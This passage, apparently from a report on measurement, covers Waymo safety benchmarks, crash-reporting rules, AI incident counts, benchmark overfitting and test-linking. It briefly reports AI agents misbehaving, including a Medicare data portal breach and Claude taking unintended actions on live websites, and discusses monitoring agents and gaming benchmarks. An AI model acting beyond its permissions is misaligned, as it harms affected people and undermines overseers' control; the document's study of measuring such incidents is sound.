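| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
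| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, about 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so the benchmark predicts. The benchmark includes a correction for under-reporting, which is uncertain because it is a national figure and local reporting habits may differ. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off, for which Waymo makes no such correction, were also 82% less frequent.

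The overall figure depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounted for 30% of the miles but 54% of the predicted crashes. The reduction in the other four areas is about 73%.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), they compared Waymo with human drivers by removing minor crashes from Waymo's total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the description of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

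Teoh and colleagues examined 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But they judged that only 64 of the incidents were serious enough that a person might have reported them. Counting only those lowers the rate to 1.28, 68% below the human rate. The robotaxis therefore look much more dangerous than human drivers or much safer, depending on which incidents are counted. The lower figure is far more credible, since the full list includes many scrapes that drivers would ignore.

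The study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two benchmarks are very different. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the injury crash rate for human drivers at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for under-reporting explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be 47% lower than the IIHS figure, so it is much more certain that Waymo's rate is lower than how much lower it is.

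*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) stressed that data on robotaxis is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. A related objection is that robotaxis have driven far fewer miles, but the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, not from the size of the gap. The robotaxis' 64 crashes over 50 million miles have a typical chance error of about 12%. The human drivers' 900,000 crashes over 222 billion miles in the same places and years have one of about 0.1%, so a larger human sample would hardly help.

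Sample size does matter for deaths. At the human rate in the study, drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of recording none, so the absence of fatal crashes in the IIHS data shows very little. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because nobody inside can get hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines federal reports from all robotaxi operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers', but the robotaxi figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. By a rough estimate, if Waymo's empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as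 often as those of its occupied cars, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so the similar reduction in crashes that set them off suggests that most of the benefit is real.

Critics also say that average human drivers set a low standard, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are. That is a reasonable question, though Teoh and colleagues add that beating average drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe. Having newer vehicles explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

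Robotaxis could also add traffic, so a lower crash rate might not mean fewer crashes. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase. The limit is much higher for robotaxi trips that replace human driving. With 82% fewer crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes increased. But if people take a robotaxi instead of a train, any crash it has is an extra one.

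### New cities and freeways

The benchmark has to change as the service grows. Suppose Waymo drives its next 100 million miles in cities as safe as Phoenix, and that over this distance human drivers would have 195 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would have 56. If Waymo kept the present average of 3.77 crashes per million miles as a fixed baseline, it would expect 377 human crashes and claim an 85% reduction instead of 71%. The claimed reduction would include 182 crashes that human drivers would not have had.

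Freeways present the same difficulty because they usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on streets and 1.0 on freeways, and a robotaxi has 0.7 on both. If the robotaxi does half its driving on each, the right benchmark is 2.4 and the reduction is 71%. The street benchmark would still give a reduction of 82%, although the robotaxi's crash rate on freeways is only 30% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo currently leaves freeways out of its comparison and plans to report them separately when it has enough miles.

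Local benchmarks solve only part of the problem. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Its present cities also get little snow, so its record there provides almost no evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's view that its safety stayed consistent while it added airports and more of the Bay Area. The headline figure is a weak test of that claim because it is cumulative. Waymo (2026) had also reported an 82% reduction through March, over about 220 million miles. If the next 50 million miles had shown a reduction of only 70%, the cumulative reduction would still have been about 80%. Separate figures for each period would show a deterioration sooner, though with wider margins of error.

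Crash rates also exclude dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after some of its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

### Changes to the reporting rules

Robotaxi operators report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. A new version took effect on 16 June 2025. For crashes without a serious consequence such as a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a tow, operators now have to report them only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, their car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. For example, if another driver hits a robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it, according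 to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

The number of reports could therefore fall in mid-2025 even if the number of crashes stayed the same. Waymo's main measures are less affected because crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments must still be reported. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes a requirement that apparently excludes low-damage crashes in which somebody hit a robotaxi and suffered an injury that didn't need hospital treatment, although Waymo says that operators must report every crash with an alleged injury. If those crashes are excluded, the counts of minor injuries before and after the change may not be fully comparable either.

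The new threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, which makes the crash rates easier to compare. Consumer Reports objected that the changes ended some reporting and did little about companies that under-report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars send back more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

NHTSA also declined to collect mileage. It regards the order as an early warning of defects and says the order isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

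Even for Waymo, researchers sometimes have to estimate the mileage for a particular period. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated mileage for June 2025 to April 2026 by interpolating between the company's published milestones. It then divided the miles among four cities according to their shares of all driving up to December 2025, which gave Austin 6.3%. But Waymo's later figures imply that Austin had about 11% of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo's driving in Austin was growing fast, so the method probably gave the city too few miles and therefore too high a crash rate.

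Jang avoids the need for mileage by using rear-end collisions, in which one car strikes another. If a car's chance of being struck depends mainly on how much it is on the road, the number of times it is struck can stand in for its mileage. Human drivers strike another car once for every time they are struck. In the more serious crashes, driverless cars struck another car 0.12 times as often as they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The method would exaggerate their safety if they braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

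Operators' wording can also bias these comparisons. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions that operators file. Damage records showed that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. He therefore used the damage records for his main estimate.

Tow records have a different bias. In the incidents Jang studied, only the robotaxi was towed in 791 cases, and only the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if it is barely damaged. A threshold based on towing therefore makes robotaxi crashes look more serious than they are.

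### When better detection raises the count

Counts of software flaws show the opposite kind of drift. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI tools that find flaws. Many of these flaws had probably been in the software for years, so the rise comes mainly from detecting a larger share of them. A company that finds and repairs twice as many flaws may have safer products than before, despite a worse record.

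The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws has roughly doubled, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If attackers had ignored all the additional flaws, the share would have fallen by about half. Part of the increase in exploited flaws may come from better detection of attacks, and attackers may not yet have used some of the newest flaws. The number exploited is still a better guide to harm than either the total number of flaws or the percentage exploited.

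### AI incidents

General counts of AI harm have most of these weaknesses. The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. AI use and press interest both grew over that year, so the increase doesn't show whether a typical use of AI became more dangerous. An entry may describe anything from a single faked picture to a fault that affected thousands of people. If an automated filter wrongly rejects a job applicant who never learns of it, the case won't appear in the database.

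AI companies can see much more than journalists can, but they choose where to look and what to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or the company may have searched those months' records more thoroughly. The list was also probably incomplete for recent months, because incidents can take months to be disclosed. The Australian government didn't hear about one of the June cases, a breach of a Medicare data portal, until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

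Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes another group of cases, in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. A comparison of the two companies' totals would favour whichever company had searched less. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations. If such cases become rarer in those evaluations, the first explanation to consider is reduced exposure, because the models have fewer opportunities to take such actions.

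It is also unclear which measure of exposure to use. Suppose incidents double from 10 to 20 in a year, while the number of users rises by 25% and agents are given four times as many tasks and take ten times as many actions.

| Measure | Change in the incident rate |
|---|---|
| Incidents per user | Up 60% |
| Incidents per task | Down 50% |
| Incidents per action | Down 80% |

All three are correct. A customer deciding whether to give an agent a task would want the rate per task, and an engineer testing a safeguard would want the rate per action. The public may care most about the doubling itself. Companies have the figures needed to calculate such rates but rarely publish them. Agents also differ in what they can do, and one that can only read files has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can send money.

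### What would make a baseline usable?

The most obvious improvement would be for one organisation to report both incidents and exposure over the same period. Teoh and colleagues recommend reporting monthly mileage for each location, with separate figures for driving with and without human supervision. They also recommend a single record for each crash and the injury scale that police use. NHTSA is planning a rule on how to assess automated driving, and the Office of Management and Budget lists measures to "predict and to track safety outcomes" among the rule's aims. AI companies could similarly publish how many tasks their agents performed, grouped by what the agents had permission to do.

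Someone also has to measure the share of events that the system catches. A company could plant 50 harmless test violations among its agents' records and count how many its monitors flag. If they flag 40 one year and 30 the next, the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, so recorded totals of 80 violations in the first year and 60 in the second would both imply about 100 real ones. With only 50 tests, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

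Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of missing incidents from two lists. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 are on both. The second list contains a third of the first list's incidents. If the lists are independent, its 50 incidents should also be about a third of all incidents, which puts the total at about 150. Two lists drawn from the same newspapers will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low.

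Events that are hard to hide, such as deaths or airbag deployments, need less correction for underreporting, but they are rarer, so chance affects their rate more. An alternative is to examine a random sample of agent tasks, as OpenAI did with its chatbots' conversations. The number of tasks checked would be known, and problems could be counted even if nobody reported them.

If the data can't be improved, a reader can still ask how wrong the baseline would have to be to overturn the result. For the factory, a drop in reporting from 80% to 60% would explain the whole improvement. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers.

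## How can a test set stay informative while developers optimise against it?

Each score gives developers a little information about the test items, and over many attempts they can use it to fit a model to those items. Organisers can slow this down by revealing less in each score, keeping the items secret, replacing them regularly or drawing them at random from a large pool. They can also keep a second measure that nobody has a reason to optimise.

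### Publishing less in each score

Machine learning competitions usually have a public leaderboard, which shows each team's best score so far on a held-out set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simple rule for running one:

1. Publish a team's first score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin.
2. Compute each later score privately and compare it with the team's published best.
3. If it beats the published best by more than the margin, publish it, again rounded.
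4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a margin of 2 points, the Ladder publishes submissions that score 70.0, 71.2, 74.4, 73.0, 75.8 and 76.6 as 70, 70, 74, 74, 74 and 76. The published score can rise only about 50 times, however many versions the team submits. This leaves few possible sequences of published scores, which limits the worst-case bound on error from reusing the test set. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. Under the Ladder, it grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies the first expression by about 32 and the second by about 1.26.

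Blum and Hardt simulated a team that submits random answers and combines the lucky ones, using 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon gave the combined answers a badly inflated score. The Ladder's error was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random submissions. Even if any improvement counted as a record, only seven or eight of 1,000 random submissions would be expected to set one and so receive a new score, which leaves the team very little to combine.

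Organisers may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that calculates the margin from how often two submissions disagree. If they disagree on 10% of 500 items, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. Blum and Hardt tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, and the top ten hardly changed. The competition had shown little overfitting, so this is mainly evidence that the Ladder does no harm to a leaderboard that is already sound.

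The main drawback is that honest developers can't see small improvements, even when they are real. The rule also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. The Ladder gives no protection if the answers were in the training data.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and four others describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, is meant for researchers with a training set and a held-out set from the same source. They can do anything they like with the training set, but they can question the held-out set only through a program. For each question, such as how accurate a certain model is, the program works as follows:

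1. It computes the answer on both sets.
2. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training-set answer. Some random noise in the threshold makes the exact held-out figure hard to work out.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget has run out, it stops answering.

Researchers whose results hold up on the held-out set learn almost nothing about it, so they can keep querying it for a very long time. The method caps only the number of queries that expose overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap as the method's limitation, because it grows only with the square of the number of held-out items.

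Dwork and her co-authors tested the reusable holdout on data with random labels, where no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. Their training and holdout sets had 10,000 examples each, and they built a model from 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both. An ordinary holdout set gave this model an accuracy of over 63%. The reusable holdout's estimate stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, in line with the 4-point threshold they had chosen. When they added 20 variables that did predict the labels, the method still let them find a good model.

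A language model is trained mostly on general text, which doesn't come from the same source as a benchmark. To use the reusable holdout, an organiser would therefore have to publish a practice set from the same pool as the hidden items.

### Agents that improve themselves

Limits on feedback matter more when software makes the submissions. Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools or code, test each change on a benchmark and keep the changes that score higher. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the changes kept are real improvements.

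In their experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies land by its forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set throughout. The researchers then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the agents never had access to, and counted the change as a false promotion if it brought no improvement there. They ran each method 30 times. These are some of the results with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples:

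| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain (points) | Accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Gain overstated by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scorer if it beats the current version | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Test each change at the 5% significance level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Split the 5% evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, the researchers' own method | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

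Of the roughly 390 changes accepted under the simplest rule, 75 (19%) were false promotions. With a larger evaluation set of 10,000 examples, the same rule still made 71 false promotions, while REUSE made none.

REUSE tells the agent only which candidate it has accepted, if any. The evaluation set can then influence the search only through those decisions, so the researchers can count every possible sequence of decisions and share a total error allowance among all the comparisons that might ever occur. With a total of 5%, each comparison in round t gets

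0.05 / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where p is the number of changes accepted so far, K is the number of candidates per round, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds in which a change was accepted. To compare a candidate with the current version, REUSE looks only at the examples that exactly one of them gets right. It accepts the candidate if luck would produce such a lopsided result less often than the allowance permits.

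With eight candidates, the allowance shrinks from about 0.0016 in the first round to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ by round 100, after three accepted changes. If the two versions disagree on 10% of the examples, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect with 2,000 examples rises from 2.7 points to 6.0 over those rounds. Detecting a 2.7-point improvement at round 100 would take 10,000 examples. A long search therefore needs a large evaluation set, or REUSE will eventually reject real improvements.

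The simplest rule made false promotions but reached the same real gain as REUSE, so those mistakes did little lasting damage here. They would matter more if each change brought some cost or risk, or if people relied on the reported gain. It is unclear why REUSE did so much better than the even split, which requires weaker evidence in most rounds. Something other than the error allowance may have contributed. The experiment used one small model on one prediction task, and Sun and colleagues leave larger tasks such as coding for later work.

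The strictest way to limit feedback is to use each test only once. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how AI systems should handle conflicting information, did this with three sets of external tests. Before each one, the researchers froze the system and wrote their hypotheses and scoring rules into a file. They recorded the file's hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The first result was useless as evidence because the scoring rule was too lenient, and the system failed the second test. After the third, the researchers found that their scoring program had read only the first part of any answer written as a list. A mistake like that is serious because once researchers have seen a test's results, they can't use it as an unseen test again.

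### Keeping the items secret

Unlike limits on feedback, a private test protects against contamination. The organiser keeps the questions secret, runs the models and publishes only the results, so developers can't train on the questions and have much less information to use for tuning.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that without the questions it is harder to understand why a score changed. Developers can still try many versions in private and publish only the best result. The questions also tend not to stay secret, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

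The custodian of a private test set may have its own interests. *IBIB* (2026) presents a private benchmark for business AI systems. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and one employee was responsible for the accuracy of the answer key. The paper discloses this, along with the fact that the study used up a private reserve of questions. It leaves out the company's own results and concedes that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader". These disclosures help, but readers still have to take the company's word for the quality of the questions.

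Organisers can make a secret test set easier to trust. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, has a public part for development and a private part for evaluation. Each item has a hash that would reveal any later change, and an outside party can audit the private part without seeing it. Both parts contain a canary, a distinctive marker that helps reveal whether a model was trained on the data. The paper warns that this design doesn't prevent every kind of gaming and works only for systems the organisers can rerun themselves.

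*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes giving the questions to an exam board with rotating members from several institutions. The board would publish summaries of each test's topics and difficulty, and release the questions after retiring them. Developers could then practise on them, and critics could check them for mistakes. The drawback is that critics would have to wait for the release. If such a board had run SWE-bench Verified, outsiders could have found its faulty tasks only after companies had stopped quoting the scores.

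Rules on conflicts of interest would help with some of the remaining problems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that nobody evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. Evaluators also shouldn't sell a company advice on fixing the problems they find, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Evaluators who follow these rules may still soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work, a subtler pressure that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes. For example, they may need the developer's permission to test its next model.

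### Replacing the items

A public test can still be hard to memorise if its questions are newer than the model's training data. LiveBench takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and a program can check every answer. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a plan to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test changes about every six months. The first update added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000, slightly less than a sixth. Ganhotra describes LiveCodeBench, which collects coding problems by date so that testers can pick those published after a model's training data ends.

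Even a frequently updated test can include questions the model has trained on. Suppose a test consists of six equal monthly batches, and a model's training data ends two months before the test. Up to four of the six batches could be in the training data. Testers could use only the two newest batches, but with a third of the questions, the random error in the score would be about 1.7 times as large.

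The evidence that organisers can keep renewing a test is stronger than the evidence that its scores stay accurate. LiveBench was still changing its questions monthly when *Position* (2026) collected results from it for 58 models. To find out whether renewal prevents inflated scores, researchers would have to give the same models old and new questions of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with school arithmetic.

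A benchmark with new questions in the same style could still fail to detect inflated scores, as the parallel form of the maths test did in the school district. Replacing questions also doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the answer to a question that is only a day old, and it makes scores from different months harder to compare.

### Drawing items at random

If a test is drawn at random from a large enough pool of questions, the easiest way to do well is to get better at everything in the pool. Suppose a developer has obtained the answers to 400 questions. Those would cover 80% of a fixed test of 500, but if the organiser instead drew 500 questions at random for each test from a pool of 100,000, only about two of the 400 would come up.

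The organiser has to write and check many more questions. Luck in the draw also adds noise to the scores, though giving competing models the same questions removes much of it, as long as no developer sees them beforehand.

A random draw of questions can represent only the pool it comes from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that many AI benchmarks reuse. Pupils sit it without a calculator, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME results wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, however many questions it answered. A program can generate an almost endless pool of questions, but a developer can learn the program's patterns instead of the individual questions.

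Sampling from live use, as in OpenAI's simulation with past conversations, avoids this problem because it draws directly from the target population, but it still misses very rare failures.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get.

### Keeping a second measure free of rewards

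Organisers can also accept that people will adapt to the main test, and measure how much they do. For this, they need more than evidence that the test worked well before anything depended on it. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from a handbook on testing, stresses that such evidence can't justify using the test to hold schools accountable.

Researchers usually check for score inflation with a separate test that has no consequences, but often no suitable test exists, and when one does, pupils may not try hard on it. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes putting audit items inside the official exam instead. These items cover the same subject but avoid the patterns that make the rest of the exam predictable.

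In questions on Pythagoras' theorem, for example, exam writers favour triangles whose sides are whole numbers, because pupils can't easily work out square roots by hand. A test-preparation book for tenth graders in Massachusetts therefore told them to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises these can often answer without understanding the theorem. A suitable audit item would allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Other audit items could cover parts of the curriculum that the exam normally leaves out.

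If the exam includes audit items from the first year, comparing gains on the audit and ordinary items gives an estimate of inflation. Suppose pupils start with 60% on the ordinary items and 50% on the audit items, and three years later they score 72% and 54%. The ordinary items show a gain of 12 points and the audit items a gain of 4, so about 8 points are probably inflation. It matters little that the audit items were harder to begin with, because the comparison is between gains.

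If the examiners add the audit items only in the third year, they see 72% and 54% but don't know how much of the 18-point gap existed at the start. They can still compare schools. If the gap is 22 points in schools that coach heavily and 15 in the others, the schools that coach heavily probably have about 7 points more inflation. This comparison doesn't show any inflation that both groups share.

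Koretz and Béguin describe five ways to introduce audit items:

| When the audit items come in | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First year, with the same items repeated | Inflation can be estimated directly | Examiners don't yet know what teachers will coach, and coaches may learn to recognise the items |
| First year, in sets that take turns | Harder to coach | Examiners still have to guess what teachers will coach |
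| After a few years | Examiners can target the coaching they have observed | Earlier inflation stays hidden |
| Some in the first year and more later | Combines a known starting point with better targeting | Takes up more of the exam |
| After a few years, with pupils elsewhere also taking them | Can recover the missing starting point | The other pupils may follow a different curriculum or make less effort |

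Examiners could try to make the whole exam unpredictable, but Koretz and Béguin think this would be impractical. It would require too many new questions and make it hard to put different years' results on one scale.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first trials, which tested whether audit items could detect score inflation in New York State. Inflation there was already well known. In the first three years of the state's testing programme, its eighth-grade maths scores had risen nearly seven times as much as its results on a national test that few teachers prepare for.

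The researchers expected the gap between ordinary and audit items to be widest where teachers had most reason to coach, especially among pupils who had narrowly missed the pass mark the year before. Many of the trials found this pattern, and the gap was also associated with school poverty. Several trials found no inflation, but they could easily have missed it because they had limited room for audit items. In one study, each pupil answered no more than four. The trials suggest that the method can work, although nobody yet knows which audit items work best.

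The larger obstacle is political, because everyone in the system benefits from rising scores and audit items can only leave the gains unchanged or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin concluded that using audit items would require a policy change or an independent party with no stake in the results. Ten years later, Koretz wrote that attempts to redesign tests this way "have not affected practice", according to a compilation by the Nonpartisan Education Review, which is critical of him.

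AI benchmarks could include audit items more easily than tests of people can, because a model doesn't get tired of a longer test. An organiser could add a few coding tasks in an unfamiliar format to each round and leave them out of the published score. If the main score kept rising while results on these tasks stayed flat, the organiser would have good reason to suspect that developers had adapted their models to the scored tasks.

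### Audit trails and validity checks

These protections are little use to readers who can't tell whether an organiser has applied them. Ganhotra therefore proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, any requirements that the tests check but the instructions don't mention, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. The organiser would also publish a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

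He would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, it published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so others couldn't simply remove the flawed tasks.

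Even if an audit trail shows that a test is clean, the test may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists check for this in two ways, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The first check can also expose tuning to a particular test. If a new model gains 10 points on one mathematics benchmark and nothing on three others, its developer has probably tuned it to the first. The check won't reveal this if the developer tunes the model to all four.

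Bean and colleagues' review shows how often the makers of benchmarks take such steps:

| Practice | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Give some evidence that it does measure this | 53.4% |
| Compare it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

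The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that only argued their tasks were realistic. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers hold back some items, test for contamination and publish a completed checklist with reasons for anything they skipped. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since. It also leaves out most of the tests that companies build and run themselves, which outsiders are least able to check.

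## How can a comparison population be replaced without breaking the trend?

Secrecy, limits on feedback and fresh items can keep a test useful for longer, but most tests eventually stop being useful. If maintainers keep the old items, the scores represent the target population less and less. But if they bring in new ones, they have to estimate how much of any change in scores comes from the change of test, and a mistake in that estimate will affect every later result.

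Linking means putting scores from two tests on one scale. It usually relies on anchors, which are items or systems measured on both tests. Exam bodies mostly use items, since this year's pupils can't sit last year's exam. AI developers can use models, because they can give the same model any number of tests.

### How one bad anchor shifts the series

Suppose a model scores 65% on an old test and 40% on its harder replacement. The organiser concludes that the new test is 25 points harder and adds 25 points to every new score. But some of the old questions were in the model's training data, and it would have scored 60% on the old test without having trained on them, so the correction should have been 20 points. A later model that scores 50% on the new test will be recorded at 75% instead of 70%.

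This mistake doesn't distort every comparison. The anchor went into the series at 65, so the later model correctly appears to be 10 points better than the anchor. But the later model also appears to lead an older model, which scored 55 without any exposure, by 20 points instead of 15.

If the organiser replaces the test twice more, each time with an anchor whose score on the outgoing test is 5 points too high, the newest models' scores will be overstated by 15 points. Random errors build up more slowly because they partly cancel. With 500 questions on each test, the measured difference between two tests has a standard error of about 3 points from chance, and the sum of three such differences has a standard error of about 5 points. Longer tests would reduce the random error but not the error from exposure.

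Adding a fixed number of points also fails near the top of the scale, where a new score of 80% would become 105%. Testing specialists therefore often use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. On that scale, the exposed anchor makes the new test look 1.02 units harder than the old one, when the correct difference is 0.81. A new score of 80% then converts to 92% on the old test instead of 90%, so the same bad anchor causes a smaller error near the top of the scale.

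Using several anchors helps to expose a bad one. If three models give corrections of 20, 21 and 25 points, the organiser has reason to check the third. The safest anchors are models that finished training before the old test came out, like the ones Zhang and colleagues used to check their new arithmetic problems, but these are also likely to be the weakest. If a model gets 30% on the old test and 1% on the new one, its scores are a poor measure of how much harder the new test is, because it would also have got about 1% on an even harder test. Models strong enough to do reasonably well on both tests are the most likely to have seen the old questions.

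### Anchors that change difficulty

Exam bodies call a change in an item's difficulty over time item parameter drift. To look for it, they compare how each anchor question has changed with how the others have. Suppose five questions appear in two years' exams:

| Question | Right in year 1 | Right in year 2 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | +0.20 |
| B | 50% | 54% | +0.16 |
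| C | 60% | 65% | +0.21 |
| D | 70% | 75% | +0.25 |
| E | 50% | 75% | +1.10 |

On the first four questions, the pupils appear to have improved by about 0.2 units. With question E included, the average improvement is 0.39, nearly twice as much. In one common check, examiners subtract the median change from each question's change and divide the result by 0.74 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the changes). They flag any question whose result is beyond a cut-off they chose in advance.

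The statistics can't show why question E became easier. If it leaked, the examiners should drop it. But if teachers have started to teach E's topic well, and the topic belongs in the subject, dropping E removes a real improvement from the results. Someone has to look at the question and find out what happened in schools.

The check also works only when most of the anchors are sound. If pupils had seen all five questions in advance, all five would have become easier together, and the examiners would have mistaken the leak for progress. Public AI benchmarks often leak as a whole, so a check for odd items may miss even severe contamination.

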